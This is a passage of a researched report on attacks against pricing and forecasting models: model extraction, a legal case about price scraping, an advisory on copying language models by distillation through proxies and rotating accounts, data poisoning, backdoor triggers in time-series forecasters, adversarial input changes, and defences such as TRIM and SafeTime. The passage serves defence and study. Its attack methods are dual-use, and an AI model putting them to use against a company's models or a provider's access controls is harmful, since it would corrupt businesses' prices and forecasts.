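The evidence on pricing is still indirect. According to *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, 2025), the largest group of attacks that train a substitute model targets image classifiers. Some of those methods generate their own queries without any real data, and *TabKD* (2026) notes that they may not suit tree ensembles or tables that mix different kinds of columns. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) attacks forecasting models by membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record or person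 was in the training data. That can violate privacy, but it does not give the attacker a working copy of the model. Many forecasting models also run inside a company, so an outsider sees only the price that follows from the forecast.

### Can a pricing function stay secret?

Arguably, a seller cannot stop others from copying its pricing model, because it has to show a price to make a sale, and enough of these prices determine the function that produced them.

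The claim about showing prices is hard to dispute, except where sellers negotiate in private. The claim that prices determine the function is weaker. It holds for the courier because the rival can choose any distance and weight. A visitor to the shop sees one price, 30, and has nothing to vary. If demand is a − bp and the unit cost is c, the shop's best price is

price = (a/b + c) / 2

If demand at price p is 100 − 2p and the unit cost is 10, the shop maximizes profit by charging 30. It also does so if demand is 80 − 2p and the unit cost is 20. A rival that sees only the price of 30 cannot tell these cases apart, however often it checks that day. It therefore cannot tell whether the shop could survive a price of 15, which is above the unit cost in the first case but below it in the second.

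Hidden inputs protect part of a function. Suppose the courier adds 3 whenever drivers are scarce, and customers cannot see when this happens. If the rival collects all its quotes within a minute, the surcharge cancels out when the rival subtracts one quote from another, so it still recovers the exact rates of 0.8 and 1.2. It gets a base charge of 5 or 8, depending on whether drivers were scarce at the time. From a week of quotes, the rival would learn that there are two base charges, but it might still not know what determines which one applies. Tramèr and colleagues uncovered hidden processing at Amazon, which sorted numbers into bins before using them, but they controlled the numbers that went in.

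Personalised prices take more work to copy. If the courier had separate rates for 200 groups of customers, the rival would need 600 quotes and a way to pose as a member of each group. Posing is easy when the group depends on an age or postcode that the visitor types in, but expensive when it depends on two years of real purchases.

Frequent retraining makes a copy go out of date, but this is little help to the courier because a rival can collect three new quotes every morning. A larger model takes longer to copy, but even daily retraining would be too slow to prevent a copy of the Bitcoin tree. BigML took about half a second to answer a query, so the 7,390 queries needed would take about an hour. If the owner also allowed only 100 queries a day, the attack would take 74 days, and a model retrained every month would change at least twice before the rival finished.

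The argument is therefore strongest for a quote form with a few inputs, all supplied by the customer. Many life insurance websites have such a form.

### Compulife v. Newman

Compulife sells software that compares life insurance prices. It keeps insurers' rates in an encrypted database, often before the insurers publish them, and runs a free website where anyone can get quotes by entering a birth date, sex, smoking status and a few other details. A group of competitors used a program to collect these quotes in bulk, known as scraping.

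*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues, 2024), written for one of the defendants, puts the collection at more than 800,000 requests in four days, all from one internet address. A person making one request a minute would need more than six working years to match that. One request could return several insurers' prices, and the trial court estimated that the defendants took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. They used the quotes on their own websites, and Compulife's sales fell.

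The defendants won the first trial in 2018 because anyone could obtain each quote. The federal appeals court for Florida reversed that decision in 2020, holding that the whole collection could be secret even if a single quote was not. The court said that taking quotes by hand would rarely be improper, but that it might well be improper to use a bot to take more than any person could. It compared using the bot to taking aerial photographs of a secret that is visible only from above.

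After a second trial, the judge found misappropriation and awarded Compulife about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. The same appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit (2024), upheld the result. It stressed that scraping can be legitimate, but that these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their requests work. One of them had also lied to Compulife to get access to its software. The law firm Proskauer reads the decision as closely tied to these circumstances.

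Diaz and colleagues replied that the website had set no limit on quotes and had not asked users to accept any terms. They argued that anyone who scrapes a page has to use its field names, which are visible in the source code. They also cited a court in Washington, D.C., that had compared automated collection of public information to using a tape recorder instead of taking notes. McCarthy's *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* had already criticised the 2020 decision as the first from a federal appeals court in more than five years to expand liability for scrapers. The objection about field names seems sound, since copying them is no more deceptive than filling in the form. The lie and the number of quotes taken are better grounds for the result, although the court did not say how many would be too many.

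The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2025, so the trade secret ruling stands (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Skips Review of Trade Secret Web-Scraping Case*, 2025). In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2025), the Southern District of Florida ruled against Compulife on its remaining claim, that the defendants had infringed its copyright in the arrangement of its website code.

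Compulife's competitors copied its quotes without needing to work out a formula. A rival who solves the courier's formula from three quotes is much safer legally, because federal trade secret law permits reverse engineering and anybody can collect three quotes by hand. An attack with 4,013 queries is harder to judge. A person making one query a minute could finish in 67 hours, so a bot would save labour but wouldn't do anything a person couldn't.

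### Copying language models, and what carries over

In September 2026 the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American language models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory on distillation (2026) describes millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The technique is legitimate, but the agencies say these companies broke the developers' terms of use.

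According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over cloud providers, resellers that hide who is asking, and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". Teams shared premium subscriptions, and software switched to another route when a developer blocked one. The same tactics would work against a pricing system and would be harder to notice, because copying a pricing model takes far fewer queries. A rival could spread the 7,390 queries needed to copy the Bitcoin tree over 400 accounts and send fewer than 20 from each.

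The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. Operators of pricing systems can watch for similar signs, such as an account that requests hundreds of quotes and never buys. The agencies also advise developers to share their observations with other companies. Competing sellers would need legal advice before doing that, since exchanging information about prices and customers can breach competition law.

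They also recommend subtly altering the answers when a developer suspects copying, so that the copy turns out worse. This works badly for prices, because a slightly worse paragraph does little harm to an innocent user, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get a wrong price. If the price is too high, the seller may lose the sale, and if it is too low, the customer may accept it.

### Defences and their cost to honest customers

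A limit on queries would have stopped 800,000 requests from one address, but it cannot stop an attacker who needs only three quotes, and it only slows one with many accounts. At 20 queries a day, one account would need about a year to copy the Bitcoin tree, while 100 accounts would need four days. The limit would also block honest customers with unusual needs, such as an office manager pricing 500 parcels before a move or a comparison website that sends the courier business. Higher limits for customers with a record of real orders would spare the office manager and make fake accounts more expensive.

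Rounding prices makes them much less accurate while giving the seller little protection. To leave a rival unsure of the distance rate by 0.1 over 100 km, the courier would have to round to the nearest 10, and a delivery worth 14.2 would sell for 10. Even then, the rival could narrow down the rate by searching for the points where the rounded price jumps. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding probabilities to four or five decimal places did not protect logistic models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than an attack using only the predicted categories. Rounding the confidence scores of regression trees had no effect, because each leaf's prediction was already unique. They noted that a service could round the predictions too, but that this would reduce their usefulness more.

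Random changes to each quote have a similar weakness, because a rival can average them out. If the courier moved every price up or down by a random amount of at most 0.5, the average of 100 quotes for the same parcel would typically be within about 0.03 of the true price. An honest customer who refreshed the page would also see the price change for no reason.

Detectors look for queries that real customers rarely make, such as a series that changes one input at a time or locates a price jump by repeatedly halving the range. The attack by Magara and colleagues discards invented inputs that lie too far from its real examples, which might also make it harder to detect. Detection is difficult mainly because copying is rare. Suppose 10 of a courier's 100,000 daily visitors are copying its pricing model, and a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 1% of the honest visitors, or about 1,000 people.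 The courier could reasonably ask everyone flagged to confirm a phone number, but it should not block them or quote them false prices.

A watermark is a deliberate oddity in a model's answers, meant to carry over into copies. The courier could add between 0.00 and 0.09 to the price at five unusual combinations of distance and weight. A rival that had independently arrived at the same prices everywhere else would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching all five additions. Customers would pay at most 0.09 extra per quote. But a rival that worked out the formula from three ordinary quotes would not reproduce the additions, and one that refitted the copy to its own sales could erase them. A matching watermark would also prove only that copying took place, and the copying may have been lawful.

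Withholding explanations has a clearer drawback. Customers often want to know why a price is high, and Khouna and colleagues point out that laws such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require transparency. The results from Magara and colleagues suggest that a seller may gain little by withholding them. It makes more sense to leave out whatever the customer does not need. The courier can explain that a parcel is expensive because it is heavy without giving the rate per kilogram, and it never has to reveal its own costs or its forecast of tomorrow's demand.

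## Poisoning the data a model learns from

Data poisoning means placing false or altered records in training data so that the model learns something wrong. The attacker does not need direct access to the model, because the company introduces the errors itself when it retrains on the corrupted data.

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski et al., 2018) distinguishes two goals of poisoning attacks. An availability attack raises the model's error across all its predictions until they are useless. An integrity attack changes only the predictions the attacker chooses. Checking average accuracy reveals an availability attack but can easily miss an integrity attack. If a shop's forecasts for 1,000 products are usually off by 5%, and an attacker doubles the forecast for one product, the average error rises only to about 5.1%.

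### One false record in five

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has four records of price and daily sales: (10, 80), (20, 60), (30, 40) and (40, 20). They lie exactly on the true demand line, q = 100 − 2p. With a unit cost of 10, the shop charges 30 and earns 800 a day.

A rival now adds one false record, 100 sales at a price of 40. The system fits a line by least squares, which means that it minimises the sum of the squared residuals. A residual is the gap between the recorded sales and the sales on the line. The new line is

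q ≈ 76.5 − 0.59p

This line implies that customers hardly react to price, so the system raises the price to 70. It forecasts sales of 35 units a day and earnings of more than 2,100. But nobody buys above 50, so the shop earns nothing.

| Price | Recorded sales | Sales on the poisoned line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 70.6 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 60 | 64.7 | −4.7 |
| 30 | 40 | 58.8 | −18.8 |
| 40 | 20 | 52.9 | −32.9 |
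| 40 | 100 | 52.9 | 47.1 |

The false record has the largest residual. If the shop deletes it and refits, it recovers the true line and the price of 30.

This remedy fails when the false record lies far from the others, because it pulls the fitted line towards itself. Suppose the rival plants 60 sales at a price of 80. The line becomes roughly 58.9 − 0.19p, and the false record's residual is only 16. The largest residual, 31, now belongs to the honest record of 20 sales at a price of 40. A shop that deleted that record would keep the false one and charge 240, unless a price bound stopped it.

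### How an attacker chooses the records

If the shop rejects any record with a price outside 10 to 40 or sales outside 0 to 100, the most harmful single record is a day with 100 sales at a price of 40, which raises the shop's price more than any other permitted record. An attacker who wants a lower price can do much less with one record. The best choice is a day with no sales at a price just above 30, which lowers the shop's price to about 27 and costs the shop about 23 a day.

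Jagielski and colleagues turned this search into an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose the false records F to maximise the error W(θ) on clean data, where θ are the parameters that minimise the training loss on the real records plus F

The attacker solves the outer problem and the victim solves the inner one by retraining. The attacker's problem is difficult because every change to a false record changes the model's parameters, and the attacker has to predict how. For linear regression, a formula gives the answer. The attack starts with copies of randomly chosen real records and flips each outcome towards the opposite end of its range, so that an expensive house becomes a cheap one. It then moves each false record a little in the direction that increases the error, refits the model and repeats until the error stops growing. Earlier attacks on classifiers kept the false label fixed,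 but Jagielski and colleagues also adjusted the outcome, since a price can take any value.

They also built a faster attack that needs only the averages and correlations of the training data and the ability to query the model. It generates artificial records with the same statistics and pushes their values to the edges of the permitted range. On the house-price data, this took about a tenth of a second, compared with more than five minutes for the full optimisation, but it was usually somewhat less harmful.

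The house-price data covered 1,460 sales, with 81 features such as floor area and location. The loan data came from the lending platform Lending Club, and the model predicted each loan's interest rate. False records made up 4% to 20% of the training data. The researchers attacked several forms of linear regression, including ridge and LASSO, which both penalise large weights.

On house prices, the optimised attack multiplied the mean squared error of ridge regression by 60. It raised LASSO's error to 0.369 with 12% false records. The researchers had scaled prices to between 0 and 1, so a typical prediction was wrong by about 60% of the price range. The loan model was harder to damage. With 20% false records, its mean squared error reached 0.038, and a typical prediction was wrong by about 19% of the range of interest rates. The researchers suggest that a straight line already fitted the loan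 data poorly, so false records could not pull the model as far from the real records.

The attacker does not need the victim's own data. When the researchers designed false records using a substitute data set and used them against the original model, the attacks mostly worked about as well as those designed with the victim's data. A competitor in the same market would already have suitable data.

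### TRIM and its critics

Statisticians had methods for fitting a line to data with errors long before anyone studied poisoning. Huber regression gives large residuals less influence than least squares does. RANSAC fits a model to a random sample and rejects the model if too many of the other records lie far from it. These methods assume that errors are accidental, so an attacker can get false records past them by placing those records close enough to the genuine ones. On the poisoned house prices, Huber regression had 3.3 times the error of ridge regression with no defence, and RANSAC had 4.7 times the error of a model trained on clean data.

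Jagielski and colleagues proposed a defence called TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model to the records that agree with it best. If the data contain n honest records and some false ones, it works as follows:

1. Choose n records at random and fit the model to them.
2. Calculate the residual of every record, including those left out.
3. Keep the n records with the smallest residuals and refit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

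For the shop, n is 4. Suppose the first random choice leaves out (10, 80) and includes the false record. The fitted line slopes slightly upwards, and the false record has the largest residual, 44. TRIM drops it, restores (10, 80) and fits the true line in the next round.

TRIM reaches the true line from four of the five possible starts. If it starts without the honest record (40, 20), it fits 60 + 0.4p, on which demand rises with price. That record then has the largest residual, so TRIM leaves it out again and stops. The squared residuals of the four records it kept add up to 1,920, compared with zero for the four honest records on the true line. The shop can therefore avoid this wrong fit by running TRIM from several starts and keeping the result with the smallest error.

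The researchers proved a guarantee for the best possible choice of n records, which TRIM does not always find. If the number of false records is a fraction α of the number of honest ones, the resulting model's mean squared error on at least a share 1 − α of the honest records is at most 1/(1 − α) times the training loss of a model fitted to clean data. At α = 20%, that is 1.25 times. The guarantee holds however the attacker chose the false records.

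In the experiments, TRIM did better than the guarantee. Its error was at most 1% higher than the clean model's on both house prices and loans, and for LASSO on house prices it was 6.4% lower. TRIM took 0.02 seconds to run on the house data.

Two papers from 2020 challenged TRIM. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) object in *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks* that the defender has to know how many records are honest, or at least a limit on that number. A shop that tells TRIM to drop one record when two are false will train on a false one. Their method gives each record a weight between 0 and 1 instead of keeping or dropping it. It measures how a record's neighbours are spread around it and compares this with the same measure for the neighbours. A record that differs sharply from its neighbours on this measure gets a low weight. The method assumes nothing about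 the attack, and it reduced mean squared error by up to 76% compared with undefended ridge regression.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) argue in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* that TRIM could take exponentially long in the worst case. The only proven upper limit on its number of rounds is the number of ways to choose n records, which exceeds 10²² for 100 honest records among 120. But TRIM needed at most a few dozen rounds in the original experiments, so the objection has mattered little in practice.

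Wen and colleagues also designed a stronger attack, which places each false record based on those already added. Their defence, Proda, draws many random groups of records and relies on at least one group containing no false ones. If 20% of the records are false, a random group of ten has about an 11% chance of containing only genuine records, so 41 groups give a 99% chance of at least one such group. They suggest that defenders who do not know how many records are false assume 20%, the highest rate most studies consider. A company that does this will discard many genuine records when nobody is attacking it.

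### Backdoors in forecasting models

Since 2024, research has shifted from poisoning single records to poisoning sequences, and from availability attacks to backdoors, which stay hidden until a trigger appears. The forecasting models in these studies take many series at once, such as the daily sales of each product, and predict future values of each.

Forecasting models learn from overlapping windows of data. If a model reads 12 days of history and forecasts the next 12, each training example covers 24 consecutive days, and the next example starts one day later. A single altered day enters 24 examples, 12 times as history and 12 times as the outcome to forecast. An altered stretch of 11 days enters 34 examples. Many of these examples contain only part of the alteration, so they are hard to sort into clean and poisoned.

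*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended backdoors to models that forecast several series together. In stretches of the training data, the attacker inserts a trigger, a small fluctuation over four time steps, and overwrites the next seven steps with a target pattern, such as a rise followed by a fall. After training, the model forecasts that pattern whenever it reads the trigger. For example, a rival could teach a shop's model that a certain fluctuation in four days' sales precedes a surge. The rival could later create that fluctuation with a few orders, and the shop would raise its prices because of the false forecast.

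BackTime plants these pairs at the points in time that a clean model forecasts worst, because tests showed the backdoor is easier to implant there. A second neural network generates the triggers and learns how the series are related, since a trigger that works on one series is likely to work on similar ones. A fixed limit keeps the triggers small, and a penalty makes their ups and downs roughly cancel out, so they resemble ordinary noise.

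By default, the attack poisons 30% of the series, with pairs that start at 3% of the time steps. Each pair lasts 11 steps, so the attacker may rewrite up to a third of each poisoned series and up to a tenth of the whole data set.

On one set of traffic data, the poisoned models' average error on ordinary inputs was 18.2, compared with 17.3 for clean models. With the trigger present, their forecasts came within 17.5 of the attacker's pattern, about as close as their ordinary forecasts came to the actual values. Two programs for detecting anomalies in time series were little better than chance at finding the altered stretches.

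Later attacks are more flexible. In BackTime, the target pattern must follow the trigger immediately and in every poisoned series at once. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Immediate Activation*, removed this restriction with TDBA, an attack that can set a separate delay for each series. They suggest that an attacker could use it to make a model predict a rise in a share price several days ahead. *BadTime* (2025) extends backdoors to forecasts of 720 steps, compared with 12 in the earlier attacks.

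Ordinary validation misses these backdoors because it measures error on held-out data that do not contain the trigger. Poisoning sometimes raises this error. On electricity data, models poisoned with BackTime had an average error of 611, compared with 369 for models trained on clean data. A company that holds only the poisoned data would still struggle to notice the increase, because it has no clean model for comparison.

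### Why older defences fail, and how TimeGuard works

*TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted thirteen defences from other fields to forecasting and found that most barely helped. Some defences judge each training example as a whole, so when the attacker has altered only 30% of the series, the other 70% hide the change. Others assume that a model learns poisoned examples at a noticeably different speed, but in forecasting the training error on poisoned and clean examples became almost the same within a few passes through the data. Checking inputs while the model is running worked little better than chance and took 4 to 100 times as long as a normal forecast.

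Retraining on data that the defender knows to be clean helped somewhat, but few companies can be sure which of their data are clean.

TimeGuard, the researchers' own defence, filters the training data separately for each series and each window. It first trains only on windows that pass two tests, then gradually admits more, up to half the data. The first test uses a model to reconstruct the past from the future. Poisoned windows tend to be harder to reconstruct this way because a backdoor links trigger to target only in the forward direction. The second test flags windows that closely resemble many others, because copies of the same poison form tight clusters.

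Against the BackTime attack on the traffic data, TimeGuard increased the distance between the triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern from 14.2 to 39.3. The best older method, which needed clean data, increased it to 22.4. TimeGuard also raised the error on ordinary inputs from 17.6 to 18.0. It gave almost no protection when the researchers made it judge whole windows instead of separate series.

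### SafeTime: looking for the repeated target

*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) proposed a defence called SafeTime that searches for the target and ignores the trigger. An attacker can vary the trigger almost freely, but the model can learn a false forecast only if false outcomes keep following the trigger.

The proof rests on a basic property of squared error, which is that the best forecast after a given history is the average of the outcomes that followed it. If the attacker adds a deviation Δ to the natural outcome whenever the trigger appears, then

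forecast after the trigger = average natural outcome + average Δ

Suppose the shop would normally sell 40 units on the day after the trigger. If the attacker always changes this figure to 64 in the training data, the average change, Δ, is 24 and the model forecasts 64. If the attacker instead raises a random half of the figures by 24 and lowers the other half by 24, the average change is zero, so the model still forecasts 40 and there is no backdoor. The attacker can vary the individual targets, but the changes must not average to zero.

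Each repetition also helps the defender, because averaging the planted figures reveals the rise they share. If the figures scatter around 64 with a standard deviation of 10, the average of 25 of them shows that rise to within about 2. The proof applies to models trained on squared error, but the defence also worked on the models the researchers mainly attacked, which were trained with a related measure that gives large errors less weight.

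Honest data also repeat themselves, since traffic peaks every morning. SafeTime therefore looks for repetition that the time of day cannot explain. It has six stages:

1. It finds movements that are unusual for their time of day, both in single series and in groups of related series.
2. It tests whether the same shape recurs around these moments more strongly than at the same time on randomly chosen other days.
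3. It works out which series carry the shape, without letting any series count as evidence against itself.
4. It predicts each suspicious series from series that are not under suspicion and checks whether the shape persists in what they cannot explain.
5. It replaces every outcome in the flagged series with an estimate calculated from the unflagged ones. The histories stay as they are, so any remaining trigger now precedes a normal outcome.
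6. The company trains whatever forecasting model it likes on the corrected data.

Obioma and colleagues measured an attack by how often a triggered forecast came closer to the attacker's target than to the truth. Some forecasts land near the target by chance, so they subtracted the same rate without the trigger and called the difference the implanted effect. Across six types of model and five data sets on traffic, weather and electricity, SafeTime reduced BackTime's mean implanted effect from 0.644 to 0.013. In the BackTime and TDBA experiments, SafeTime found 2,759 of the 2,765 poisoned series and wrongly flagged 124 others.

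#### An attacker who knows the defence

The researchers then gave the attacker SafeTime's algorithm, its settings and the exact data the defender would receive, so the attacker could test every candidate poison in advance. Starting from BackTime, it varied the planted targets and redrew the copies in any series SafeTime flagged, for up to six rounds.

SafeTime reduced the effects implanted by the poisons that used all the chosen series from between 0.606 and 0.946 to at most 0.015. The attacker also tried raising the target when sales or traffic had been rising and lowering it when they had been falling, so that the deviations averaged about zero overall. The model can still learn this rule, because the average deviation for a given history is not zero. SafeTime left an effect of at most 0.049 from this attack.

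One attack succeeded because SafeTime never flagged one of the 96 poisoned electricity series. The attacker restored the other 95 to their clean state and kept a backdoor in that one. Depending on the variant, the backdoor's effect was 0.542 or 0.565 before the defence and 0.495 or 0.559 after it. The researchers point out that the attacker had to give up 95 of the 96 series. That is less reassuring for a seller, because a rival may care about only one product.

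#### Compared with TimeGuard

Obioma and colleagues ran both defences on the same poisoned data. The table shows how often triggered forecasts were closer to the attacker's target than to the truth, and how error on ordinary inputs changed.

| Defence | BackTime succeeds | Ordinary error | TDBA succeeds | Ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | | 54.0% | |
| TimeGuard | 31.1% | +3.9% | 55.1% | +6.2% |
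| SafeTime | 13.8% | −8.0% | 32.0% | −3.9% |

Without the trigger, forecasts from the undefended models were nearer the target 15.1% of the time for BackTime and 35.5% for TDBA, so SafeTime removed almost all of the trigger's effect. TimeGuard did not help against delayed targets. SafeTime runs only once per data set, which took one to fourteen minutes on a single processor core, while TimeGuard makes every model take longer to train.

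When the attacker had poisoned just one electricity series, TimeGuard reduced the attack's success rate to 0.1% on the researchers' default forecasting model, compared with 13.4% for SafeTime. TimeGuard also helped when every series was poisoned, and Nguyen and colleagues gave it a score of 0.748 on a scale where 0.5 means no net benefit and 1 is perfect.

SafeTime assumes that the attacker has poisoned only a minority of the series, because it needs clean ones to rebuild the rest. When BackTime poisoned half of them, SafeTime still found at least 98.8% of the poisoned series in 29 of the 30 combinations of data and model. In the other, it found only 1 of 160, and the backdoor survived almost intact. A retailer that gets all its sales records from one supplier cannot assume that most series are clean, since a dishonest supplier could alter all of them.

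Small data sets are another weak point. On clean weather data with only 21 series, SafeTime wrongly flagged 8, and the models trained afterwards had 4.4% more error on average. On the other four clean data sets, the average error changed by about half a percent at most.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

All these results come from experiments in which researchers poisoned public data sets themselves. Neither Jagielski and colleagues nor the BackTime, TimeGuard and SafeTime papers describe a confirmed case of an attacker poisoning the training data of a commercial pricing or forecasting system. The experiments show what such an attacker could achieve, but they can't be used to estimate how often anyone tries.

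The real incidents closest to data poisoning are the false bookings described earlier, on a flight that Amadeus monitored and allegedly on Uber in India. The published accounts do not show that a model learned from these bookings or set a wrong price because of them. A company's training data could be poisoned without the company knowing, since the result looks like an ordinary bad forecast.

Planting false records about one product is probably a more realistic threat than a backdoor, because a few fake accounts may be enough. The backdoors in these experiments required the attacker to rewrite long stretches of many time series and later insert a trigger into the live data. A data supplier or an employee might be able to do that, but few customers could.

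### A hard case: a real surge in demand

Suppose the record of 100 sales at a price of 40 is genuine, but a television programme had featured the product and demand returned to normal the next day. The shop should still leave the record out when it sets its everyday price. TRIM would also leave it out, but only because it fits the other records poorly.

But perhaps a competitor has closed and demand has risen permanently to 180 − 2p, which also gives 100 sales at 40. The best price is now 50, at which the shop would sell 80 units and earn 3,200 a day. If the shop discards the new record as poison, it keeps charging 30, sells 120 units and earns 2,400. If it adds the record to the four old ones, it charges 70, sells 40 units and also earns 2,400. Either way it earns 800 a day less than it could, because the old and new records describe different markets and no single line fits both.

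TRIM cannot distinguish drift from poison because both produce records that disagree with the majority. If it keeps eight of the last ten daily records, it can exclude the first two days of new demand, but on the third day it has to include at least one new record. Dropping more records protects the shop against more false ones but makes the model slower to adjust to a real change.

SafeTime would not flag a surge that happened only once, because it needs at least three occurrences of a pattern. It might mistake irregular promotions for an attack, because a discount campaign that raises sales of the same forty products in the same way several times a year resembles a planted target. If SafeTime flagged those products, it would replace their sales with estimates based on products that were not on promotion, and the model would learn that promotions do not affect sales. The published tests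 used no retail sales, so how often this would happen is unknown. A calendar of promotions would help the company recognise such false alarms, but it would not list unplanned surges.

The shop can test whether the record is false by charging 40 for one more day. It will sell about 20 units if the record was false and about 100 if demand has changed. Either way, the test costs the shop 200 compared with charging the best price that day, while a wrong guess costs 800 every day until somebody notices. The shop should count only orders that customers have paid for and kept, because a rival who faked the first record could otherwise fake the test as well.

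## False inputs to a running model

Input manipulation means altering a trained model's inputs so that its output is wrong, although the model itself is unchanged. The forecasts recover as soon as the inputs are correct again, whereas a poisoned model keeps making errors until the company retrains it on clean data. A company that suspects an attack can therefore run the model on trusted inputs. If the forecasts look right, the problem is probably in the live data. However, a backdoored model would also pass this test unless the trusted inputs happened to contain the trigger.

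### How a small change moves a forecast

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples measures each day's demand by adding twice the price to the number of sales. At a price of 30 it sells 40 units, which gives 100. Its model forecasts tomorrow's figure from the last five days:

forecast = 0.9 × yesterday + 0.5 × two days ago − 0.3 × three days ago − 0.2 × four days ago + 0.1 × five days ago

The weights add up to 1, so five days at 100 produce a forecast of 100. The negative weights help the model follow a trend.

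An attacker can add or delete up to 10 sales in each day's record. Adding 10 to every day raises the forecast by 10. Adding 10 on the three days with positive weights and deleting 10 on the two days with negative weights raises it by 20, because all five changes push the forecast up. The shop then charges 35 instead of 30 and loses 50 a day. Random changes of the same size would partly cancel out.

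These weights are the model's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. In a neural network the gradient depends on the current inputs, so the attacker has to calculate it afresh each time. The simplest method moves every input by the full permitted amount in the direction that increases the error:

altered input = input + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

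Here ε is the largest change the attacker allows, and the sign is +1 or −1. Stronger versions take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

Calculating a gradient requires access to the model. An attacker who doesn't have the model can build a copy, for example by model extraction, and use it to design the changes. This works only if the original is sensitive to the same changes.

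### Choosing when to attack, and what to aim for

Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026), in *INTARG*, attacked a small neural network that forecasts household electricity use one step ahead. They used about two million readings, one per minute, from one household, and about 500,000 from each of 25 houses in Austin, Texas. The attacker could see the whole model and change its inputs, but could not change the model, its training data or the program that looked for attacks. To avoid notice, the attacker altered the input at fewer than 10% of time steps.

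INTARG's best-known result is an error up to 2.42 times that of an older attack that did not choose its moments. On the Austin data, scaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.241 under INTARG and 0.100 under the older attack. The results tables do not give the error at the same moments without an attack, so it is unknown how much either attack worsened the forecast. INTARG's advantage was smaller when both attacks could make larger changes. In one such test on the single household, the error was 0.310 under INTARG and 0.287 under the older attack.

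INTARG's rule for choosing when to attack makes the result harder to interpret. The model gives a range for each forecast, and INTARG attacks when this range is unusually wide. The researchers describe these as moments of high confidence, but a wide range normally means that the model is unsure. Some of the extra error may therefore occur because these moments were already hard to forecast.

A detector for altered inputs did poorly against INTARG. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, was between 0.02 and 0.27, where 1 is perfect. Against the older attack, it scored between 0.24 and 0.60. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues explain that the detector still caught many attacks but also flagged many clean inputs.

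A rival would usually prefer to push a forecast in a particular direction. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests an attack that tries to move forecasts towards a series 10% above the true values by making a small change to the historical data. The attack also compares the regular cycles in the altered and original data, because a change that disrupted the daily rhythm would be easier to notice.

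The researchers tested two models on six data sets, with full access to the models. The average distance between one model's forecasts and the target fell from 0.216 to 0.086 in standardised units on weather data, and from 0.247 to 0.154 on electricity data. These results show that an attacker can steer a forecast, but they don't measure how much harm it would do. The researchers calculated the target from the actual future values. A live attacker would not know these and would have to use another target, such as 10% above the model's own forecast.

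### One moment can have only one value

Many of the earlier attacks could not have happened outside a laboratory. Forecasting models take overlapping windows of data as input, so each reading appears in many windows. The attacks calculated changes for each window separately, which usually gave the same reading conflicting values.

In the shop's model, Monday's sales have a weight of 0.9 in the forecast for Tuesday and −0.3 in the forecast for Thursday. To raise both forecasts as much as possible, an attacker would need Monday's record to show 10 extra sales when the shop forecasts Tuesday and 10 missing sales when it forecasts Thursday. If each day can have only one false figure, the best way to keep the forecast high is to add 10 sales every day. The forecast then rises by 10 instead of 20. The shop charges 32.5 and loses 12.5 a day, a quarter of what it would lose if the attacker could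 change Monday's figure between forecasts.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, measured this difference on real data. Their models read 96 time steps and forecast the next 96, and the attacker could change each value by up to 10%. On road traffic data, older gradient attacks raised the mean squared error of the TimesNet model by 60% to 105% when they could give the same moment different values, but by only 1% to 4% when each moment had a single value. Some of the older attacks slightly improved another model's traffic forecasts.

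The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks, because the researchers resolved conflicting values in them by picking one at random. The researchers' own attack adds up the gradients from every window that contains a given moment, then chooses the change that does the most damage overall. It raised TimesNet's error on the traffic data by 15.5%.

Su and colleagues also tested attackers who could not see the target model and designed their changes using a different one. The table shows the average increase in mean squared error across four models.

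| Data | Attacker sees the target model | Attacker uses a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Electricity use | 25.7% | 8.0% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 2.1% |

Squaring the errors makes these increases look larger than they are. A 25.7% rise in mean squared error means that a typical error grows by about 12%. The largest rise was 55.6%, for one model of electricity use, which means its typical error grew by about 25%.

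Even the consistent attack gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage, because it calculates the changes for the whole test period together, using later readings and the actual outcomes. A real attacker altering Monday's sales on Monday would not know Thursday's sales. INTARG works on data as they arrive, but it appears to have the older problem of contradictory values. It leaves the input clean at every step it does not select, so the same reading could be false in one window and correct in the next.

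None of these three papers describes an attack on a forecasting system in commercial use. Their experiments suggest that small, carefully chosen changes can make forecasts moderately worse. Most attackers would find it easier to make one large change to a reading that nobody checks.

### The weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport

In April 2026, somebody appears to have tampered with a weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, used the station's readings to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use the readings for take-offs and landings. Nobody is known to have attacked a forecasting model, but the case is relevant here because the suspected tampering decided bets that an automated system paid out based on a single data source.

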